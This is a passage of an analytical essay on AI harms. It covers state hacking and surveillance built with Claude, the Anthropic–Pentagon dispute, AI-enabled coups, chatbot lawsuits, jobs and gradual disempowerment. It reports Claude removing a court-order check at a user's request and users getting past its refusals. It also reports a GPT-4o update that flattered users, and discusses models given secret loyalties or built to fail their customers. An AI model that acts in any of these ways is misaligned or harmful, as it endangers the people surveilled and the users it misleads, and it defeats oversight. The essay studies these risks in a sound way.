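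A 2026 campaign seems to have been more productive. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from an authority in North Africa. Its AI agents also monitored whether security products detected its tools, and altered the tools until they went undetected. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers to start again, and automation removes much of the work this involves.

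By this time criminals and a lone activist were running campaigns as complex as those run by states. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, which makes it harder for a victim to know whether to contact the police or the foreign ministry.

A company's refusals and bans work only while the state needs that company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models run locally.

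The campaign seems to have failed, because hardly anybody saw it. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had no engagement, and none of the videos had more than four views, though OpenAI probably found only part of the operation. Using a model to write more propaganda doesn't ensure that people will see it. States have kept trying, however, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) exposed another network of Chinese origin, which had used false identities to join the American argument over new data centres.

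### Taking the model itself

A spy who copies a model's weights, the very large file of its trained parameters, can use the model as freely as if it were open-weight. Closing the spy's account would not end this use, because the developer can't recall the stolen copy.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways an attacker could get at a model's weights, and defined a security level for each step on RAND's scale of attackers. They judged that developers could not yet withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and would need help from government security agencies to do so.

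Developers can keep fewer copies of a model's weights, limit who has access to them and require two people for any sensitive change. They can also restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If those machines can send out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives staff time to notice.

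The restriction does not protect secrets that fit on a page, such as a better training method. It also does not stop an employee whose job requires full access, and a state can pressure such a person in ways few criminals could. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who was looking for informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria and picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang.

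Developers can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its file. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. This is a normal way to make a cheaper model, but Anthropic says that seven Chinese developers covertly distilled Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. Another developer, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's best-defended public model and moved to models whose safeguards it thought were weaker.

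Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the companies themselves, and copying a competitor for profit falls outside the state pathway. The copying is relevant here because a government can use the resulting models, and the original developer's safeguards don't carry over to them. However, Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved.

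One side effect of the copying was that Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude while letting them think they were using its own Kimi model. One user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, but this user reached Claude without trying to get around its rule about who may have an account.

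### Controls on chips

Chips are much harder to copy than weights. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. The US has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule aimed at such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

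There is fairly good evidence that computing power is scarce in China. Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

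It is less clear how much the chip shortage holds back Chinese models. China's best open-weight models are months, not years, behind the leading American ones, and TechNode reported in December that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Epoch AI compared two sites, not two countries, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. Critics add that the controls send Chinese customers to Huawei, which helps fund a rival industry. The controls presumably also make distillation more attractive. A lead of some months is still valuable if defenders use it, which Project Glasswing was meant to let them do.

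The controls have almost no effect on espionage of the kind Anthropic found, because the Chinese and Russian groups used an American model and needed no advanced chips of their own. The controls also have little effect on a government's use of an open-weight model to watch its own people, because running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one.

### Surveillance with few people

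In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. Anthropic reports that Mali's state intelligence service got a system for monitoring some 25 million SIM cards with the help of a single consultant, who used Claude as the main engineering workforce. The system covered all three national mobile networks and could write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the check for a court order from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

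Anthropic banned the consultant's account. The ban stopped further engineering but not the surveillance, because the intelligence service was running the system on local computers with a different model. AI replaced the programmers, but the Malian service still needs officers to read the dossiers and act on them, which limits the comparison with East Germany.

In China, AI has begun to replace intelligence analysts. Anthropic describes a religious-affairs intelligence unit that once comprised many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The unit's targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan civil-society groups and Falun Gong, and each file had a place to record leverage that the state might use. In Iran, an organisation with offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. It used Claude to build screens for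 a case-management system in which every person's record had a tab for "action".

Claude refused inconsistently. It declined a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. In the Iranian cases it refused explicit requests to profile people but carried out many of the programming tasks. As with the group building tools to steal passwords, Claude refused most reliably when the harm was obvious. Harm is less obvious in a request for case-management code, which looks much the same for a hospital as for a secret police force.

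Anthropic could cut these users off because they were breaking its rules. It cannot cut off a government that builds its own models, and it has only a limited ability to cut off a government that is its customer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions for a new deployment and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth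 ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, under a power Congress created in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply the model without the restrictions. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the formal designation followed in March.

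Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the department's reasoning in a memo. He argued that a hostile company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack would reasonably object to having to make such a call. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the government in court. It argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

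Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She treated it as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. Michael was still writing to Amodei about a contract the day after the date on the designation, and said he thought they were "very close".

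A month later a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted 2–1 for the opposite result under a different procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from national-security work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

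The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Lin's ruling also remained in effect at the time. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that, even after Lin's decision, Michael insisted the designation still applied. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because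 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What can hold a government back

The limits in dispute were contract terms, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have learned of a breach, because it can't see what the department asks Claude. The terms might still have given a lawyer or an officer inside the department grounds to object. But one supplier's refusal restrains a government only if no competitor steps in. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

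| Restraint | Who can remove it | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government, by changing supplier | An official reports it |
| The model's training | Anyone able to retrain or replace the model | Testers find that the model no longer refuses |
| Statute | The legislature | Inspectors, journalists or whistleblowers find out |
| Court order | A higher court | The winning party notices and goes back to court |
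| Military directive | The department that issued it | The department's own reviewers find it |
| International agreement | Any state that withdraws or never joins | Other states inspect or spy |

A statute can bind every agency, whichever company supplies the model, but legislators tend to exempt defence. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar exemption. American surveillance law regulates how agencies collect information more than how thoroughly they analyse it. An agency can buy location records from a data broker without a warrant, and a model could read millions of them, far more than a few analysts could use. A statute also needs someone to enforce it, as the Malian case shows.

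Courts can enforce the law only after someone sues, and people under secret surveillance rarely know enough to sue. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was monitoring them. Judges are also cautious in wartime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, when the appeals court refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, it weighed one company's possible losses against interfering with military procurement "during an active military conflict".

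A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and says that people make the final decisions.

Requiring a person to approve every strike is a weaker safeguard when that person has less time to decide. If ten officers each spend an eight-hour shift reviewing targets that a model has proposed, they have 16 minutes per target for 300 targets, but only about a minute and a half for 3,000. At that pace, they have little time to find the model's mistakes.

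International agreement is furthest off. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. A treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that a person steers and a drone that picks its own targets may differ only in their software.

A statute with independent inspectors looks like the most dependable of these restraints in a democracy. Since a statute can take years to pass and contract terms can apply within weeks, the terms have some value as a stopgap, even when the supplier can't enforce them.

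### The need for other people's cooperation

All these restraints depend in the end on officials who are willing to observe them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could free a would-be dictator from needing such people. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Seizing or keeping power has always required many people's cooperation.
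2. Those people sometimes refuse, and their refusal has stopped abuses.
3. AI systems will be able to do much of their work.
4. AI systems will obey whoever controls them, even where people would have refused.

If all four hold, a small group could take over a country with far less support than it would have needed in the past. Amodei makes much the same argument in his January essay about rulers who already hold power. He wants firm limits inside democracies too, to prevent what he calls "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

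A coup may need only a few military units, as long as everyone else believes that it has succeeded and stays at home. The danger is therefore greater, because the plotters would not have to replace a whole army with machines. But they would still need the rest of the population to give in, and it is not obvious that AI would make that happen.

Soldiers' refusals to obey orders have had mixed results. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters, but other commanders obeyed and the army cleared Tiananmen Square. Refusal seems to work when enough people expect others to refuse. It is an unreliable check, but losing it would still matter.

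AI can largely handle files, translation and propaganda, as the Chinese and Malian cases show. It is less able to supply physical force, because drones and robots need factories, fuel and mechanics, and no government has enough of these machines to police a large country. Davidson and colleagues are mostly concerned with future systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy, so the premise that AI can do the work is partly a forecast.

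Today's models refuse some requests and sometimes ignore instructions, which casts some doubt on the fourth premise. But persistent users got round Claude's refusals, and a government that holds a model's weights can try to train it to stop refusing. Disobedient models might disrupt either a coup or the defence against it.

Even if every premise is right, the conclusion doesn't follow when the plotters' opponents have equally good AI. Courts, opposition parties, newspapers and rival agencies could use it to uncover a plot and organise resistance. The risk of a successful plot therefore depends largely on whether a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems. The people most likely to have that access first work for the developers.

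Davidson and colleagues worry about company executives as well as heads of state. A developer's leaders might keep their best model to themselves and use it to plan and carry out a seizure of power. Or someone inside the company might give a model a secret loyalty, so that it works normally for everyone until it has an occasion to serve one person. If ministries and armed forces then adopted the model, it would still have that loyalty. A model that helps to train its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

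A company has no soldiers, so a government could stop it by sending troops to its data centre, but only if the government notices in time and its forces don't depend on the company's model. Employees might also notice and speak out, but this protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work of building the next model.

Katsas's opinion raises a related concern, that a developer could design a model to fail its government customer. Lin found nothing to support this concern in Anthropic's case. She noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test each Claude model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why such tests would be insufficient. But tests can miss behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. Governments worried about sabotage and citizens worried about coups should both want outsiders to be able to check how a developer trained its model.

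Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, along with strong security against tampering. An embedded evaluator could watch for changes that a test of the finished model might miss. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several institutions instead of one, and to train models to refuse to help with a coup. But a model that judges for itself whether an order is part of a coup may sometimes reject a lawful order, and the Pentagon complained of that kind of unreliability.

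### Why democracies want these tools

People who oppose tight limits on military AI point out that rival states won't observe them. Russian and Chinese services already use AI agents to steal secrets, and a democracy that held back would have to defend itself with slower tools. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage. Conquest by a dictatorship would also end a country's freedom as surely as a coup would. Voters can also remove a government, unlike the chief executive of an AI company.

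Anthropic accepts much of this. Its contract allowed offensive hacking, and Amodei said in February that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. In his essay he favours using AI for national defence, except in ways that would make democracies more like their autocratic opponents.

Defence is a stronger argument for autonomous weapons than for mass surveillance at home. An attack by thousands of drones may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, and Anthropic's objection that Claude is too unreliable for the job could weaken as models improve. Reading the whole population's messages would not stop a drone, and although it might catch some foreign agents and terrorists, investigators can also pursue them with warrants against particular suspects. The department says it asked only for lawful uses. How much that would protect Americans depends on surveillance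 laws that Congress mostly wrote when the government still needed people to read the messages.

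## Harm from ordinary company deployment

Ordinary company deployment leaves some people worse off even though no user is malicious and the product does roughly what its makers built it to do. Banning accounts doesn't prevent this harm, and isolating the model would stop the product from reaching people, which is its purpose.

The boundary between harm from system behaviour and harm from ordinary deployment is open to argument. If a companion chatbot urges a teenager to hurt himself, the harm belongs under system behaviour, because the maker didn't want the chatbot to do that. Harm from ordinary deployment includes a lonely teenager who stops seeing his friends after using a chatbot that is warm, always available and good at keeping a conversation going, since the product is working as its maker intended. Real cases often involve some of both.

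### One user in 100,000

A harm that is very rare for each user can still affect many people if a system is widely used. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. It would harm one person a decade if it had 10,000 users, and 10,000 people a year if it had a billion. A billion users is realistic, since Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

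The company could easily miss the problem before release. A year-long trial with 10,000 people would have a 90 per cent chance of including no victims, and the company would need about 300,000 participants for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. It would also have to recognise that the chatbot was responsible. If 10 people in 100,000 suffer the same harm every year without the chatbot, and the chatbot raises that to 11, a trial would need roughly 16 million people with the chatbot and 16 million without it to detect the difference reliably. Medicine has a similar problem with rare side effects, so drug regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug, but there is no equally well-established system for chatbots.

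The same product may also protect people. If it prevents this harm in two other users per 100,000, it reduces the total number of victims by 10,000 a year. That is a good reason to keep the chatbot on sale, but it leaves open what the company owes the 10,000 people it harmed.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't separate people who were already in distress from those who became distressed while using ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. But a small change in how the model answers such messages could still affect many people.

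### Reasonable choices that add up

Harm can also accumulate from decisions that each make sense. Suppose 100 accounting firms each train ten new accountants a year. One firm finds that a model does its trainees' work more cheaply, so it stops taking trainees and hires experienced accountants from its competitors when it needs them. The profession now trains 990 people a year instead of 1,000, and hardly anyone notices. If all 100 firms do the same, in ten years there will be few experienced accountants left to hire.

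The model worked properly in every office, so repairing it cannot remove this harm. This is a structural risk, which Grey and Segerie (2025) call systemic in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They point out that the usual ways of holding someone accountable work badly when so many people and organisations share responsibility.

### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or real people. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations with one of its chatbots. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other families also sued, including one that alleged a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old son to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable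 response to limits on his screen time.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Garcia's case, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A judge must assume the allegations are true at that point in a case, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

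No court is now likely to rule on the families' claims. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. The companies disclosed no terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

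Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but its accounts suggest that it would have been in trouble even without lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, but its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability can drive a harmful product off the market, and it has no bearing on whether the product was harmful.

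The chatbots will probably stay in service. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney is paying $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The court still has to approve both deals and has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

The sale of Character.AI's assets raised a privacy problem. Under the terms first proposed, the assets included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. People had written to the chatbots about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Character.AI states in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not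 receive any under-18 accounts or their data, but will receive adults' chat histories so that those users can continue where they left off.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces more lawsuits than Character.AI did. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases in California. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told the broadcaster KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). In an earlier case, OpenAI has denied that its product was responsible for the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine.

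Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they weren't. The states say the products encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent.

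These are all allegations. The number of complaints shows that many people believe ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives, but the eight states share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common, so they aren't eight independent assessments.

### Flattery that users reward

The claim that models learn to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy, has better support than most because OpenAI has described how it happened. If users give a thumbs-up to 70 per cent of honest answers and 80 per cent of flattering ones, training a model on those ratings will teach it to flatter, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

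In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the ratings from users who tried it were good, so OpenAI released the update.

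The flattery was at first a case of system behaviour. If a company discovers it and keeps it because customers like it, the company has made a product decision, and any later harm counts as harm from ordinary deployment. The suits against OpenAI depend partly on whether it did this.

It is much less certain how often flattery or companionship does lasting damage. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

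### Product liability, age limits and design duties

Product liability makes a company pay when a defect in its product injures someone. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, for instance because a safer design was available, and that the defect caused the injury. This kind of liability works well for rare harms among many users because the victim and the seller can be identified, and no regulator has to foresee the problem. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose what its staff knew.

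Proving that a chatbot harmed a particular user is difficult. If a chatbot raises the yearly rate of some harm from 10 in 100,000 to 11, only one in eleven of the users harmed would have avoided it without the chatbot. Courts usually ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, so on statistics alone every claimant would lose, including the one the chatbot harmed. Chatbots often leave a full record of the conversation, which is better evidence than most hazards leave, but it can't establish what the person would have done without the chatbot.

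Liability also compensates people only if the company can pay. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August 2026, and the buyer of a bankrupt company's assets usually takes them free of most old claims. Compulsory insurance would help, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect the product before covering it. The EU's revised product liability directive makes the law clearer in Europe by expressly counting software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

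Age limits protect minors, whom both companies and legislators regard as especially vulnerable. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Lawyers for the families doubted how well it would enforce this, and worried about young users who had become dependent on a chatbot and would suddenly lose it. Checking ages also means collecting documents or face scans from adults. Age limits don't protect adult users, such as the 23-year-old graduate student in Texas whose family blames ChatGPT for his death.

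Design duties apply to users of every age. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human. Such reminders are easy to ignore. Rules about training, such as a duty to test for flattery before release and publish the results, would get closer to its cause. But regulators would need to define flattery well enough to distinguish it from kindness, and a chatbot that becomes cold or ends the conversation when someone is in distress may also do harm.

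### Four studies of jobs

Workers harmed by a company's use of AI rarely have direct evidence, such as a transcript, to show a judge. An employer that buys a model and then hires fewer graduates hasn't injured anyone in particular, and the people it would have hired usually never find out. Economists have to infer the effect on hiring from statistics, and four prominent studies in 2026 gave different impressions of it.

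| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, US | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, against that of their peers | 19 per cent lower |
| Banque de France, France | Permanent hiring of young people since late 2022, by exposure to AI, and total headcount | Hiring fell more in exposed occupations; headcount showed no discernible fall |
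| Statistics Canada, Canada | Hiring in jobs with more and less exposure to AI | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, US | White-collar jobs, against the trend before the pandemic | 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicts |

In 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to put the gap for young workers at 13 per cent. The title of their August 2026 paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France published its findings in October in *Generative AI*. In November, Head Topics reported the Canadian study, and Axios reported the Burning Glass study in *1m+ missing jobs*.

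The disagreement is partly about whether to count hiring or headcount. If a firm with 100 staff normally replaces ten leavers a year but hires only eight people, its hiring falls by 20 per cent but its headcount by only 2 per cent, which is easy to miss. One would therefore expect the French combination of weaker hiring and steady headcount early on, whether or not AI is the cause. French employers also find it hard to end permanent contracts, so they tend to adjust by hiring less.

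Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs can also overstate how many people are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and then ten move from the first group to the second. Employment in exposed jobs is now 18 per cent lower than in the others (90 against 110), although everyone still has work. A gap of 19 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people are unemployed, because they may have found other, possibly worse, jobs.

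The Burning Glass study measures the shortfall against an extension of the old trend, so its figure includes the effects of everything else that has changed since the pandemic. Technology companies had hired heavily in 2021, and interest rates rose sharply from 2022. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This rules out a general slump, but office work could still have declined for reasons other than AI. The study describes AI only as a possible cause and attributes the gap to people never being hired rather than to layoffs.

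The Canadian result is the best reason for caution. If employers are hiring fewer young people even for jobs that AI can't do, something other than AI must be discouraging them. AI may also be reducing hiring in exposed jobs, and the American and French figures suggest that it is. But "exposure" usually measures how much of a job a model could do, not whether the employer has adopted one.

On this evidence, getting a first job in the most exposed occupations has probably become harder for young people, at least in the US and France. None of the four studies found large numbers of people losing jobs they already had. This resembles the pattern at the accounting firms, where the damage appears years later as a shortage of experienced staff.

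### Income, training and taxes

The pattern also affects which safeguards would help. Unemployment benefits in most countries go mainly to people who have worked and paid contributions, so they do little for a graduate whom nobody has hired. A subsidy for employers who take trainees would address this problem better, because it would cover a cost that each firm has a reason to avoid. Some of the money, however, would go to firms that would have taken trainees anyway.

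Retraining, which is popular with politicians, depends on predicting which jobs will still exist when the course ends. A college that moved its students from translation to programming in 2021 would not have helped them. Short courses that prepare people for existing vacancies are a safer use of public money than long courses based on forecasts.

Governments could also change their tax systems, which can favour machines over people. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of 25 to 34 per cent, but software and equipment at about 5 per cent after a 2017 reform. An employer might therefore replace a worker with a model that is no better, to lower its tax bill. Moving the two rates closer would reduce that incentive without anyone having to define AI. A special tax on AI would raise money from the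 companies that gain most, but it would also discourage uses that make everyone richer, and companies could avoid it by running their models abroad.

If AI eventually did most paid work, governments would need to support people in other ways, such as a basic income or shares in a public fund. Money wouldn't replace everything that work provides. Grey and Segerie describe a possible future in which people live safely and comfortably but lose their sense of purpose because AI does everything they used to be proud of doing.

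### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many organisations can each make a sensible choice of supplier and still leave society exposed if they all choose the same one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. CrowdStrike was a reasonable choice for an individual airline, which had no reason to consider how many other airlines and hospitals had also chosen it.

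Frontier models add a less visible form of this problem, because companies that use the same model can all make the same mistakes. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one in ten good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use one model that wrongly rejects the same people each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, a tenth of good applicants can't get a job with any of them.

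Individuals can depend on a supplier too. Character.AI warned in October that it would wind down its platform if it received no suitable bid. Users would then have lost characters that some of them had talked to for years.

Competition policy addresses the number of suppliers. Regulators can block mergers and require companies to let customers move their data and records to a rival. But merger rules deal mainly with the purchase of companies, so they are harder to apply to arrangements like Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, worth $2.7 billion according to Nolan, in which Google only licensed technology and hired people. Having more suppliers is also not enough if their models are trained on similar data and make similar mistakes.

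Public capacity means that a government keeps some ability of its own, such as computers and staff who can run a model on them. If a tax office lost access to its usual model for a month, it could then keep working with a weaker one. A publicly owned frontier model would offer more independence, but it would be very expensive and might always lag behind commercial models. For most countries, a modest backup seems the better investment. A backup can't help with a subtler kind of dependence, in which people no longer need to take part at all.

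### The gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any coup or rogue AI, if companies and governments just keep choosing AI over human workers because it is cheaper and better.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
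2. AI will be able to replace people in most of these roles.
3. Organisations that keep people in them anyway will lose out to those that don't.
4. As institutions need people less, people will have less power to make institutions serve them, and failures in one institution will make the others harder to correct.
5. So human influence could shrink gradually, and perhaps permanently.

The first premise has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers, and many of them are unresponsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the need that helped create them weakens. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners can vote, and Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that nobody has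 yet seen how secure the vote is in a country that needs hardly any of its citizens.

The second premise is a forecast. The four employment studies describe slower hiring, mostly of young people, which falls far short of replacing people in most roles. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If this gap lasts, people will keep much of the work that involves judgement. But models have already done many things that people predicted they couldn't, so the gap is weak protection for jobs over several decades. People may still prefer human nurses and judges to equally good machines, but they probably won't feel the same about bookkeepers.

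Competition, the third premise, is strongest where no common authority sets the rules. A country can pass a law requiring a human judge in every court, and then no court gains by using a machine. Countries compete with each other under no such law, and a government that insisted on slower human decisions might fear falling behind its rivals. Developers face similar pressure, which is mainly a question for safety law.

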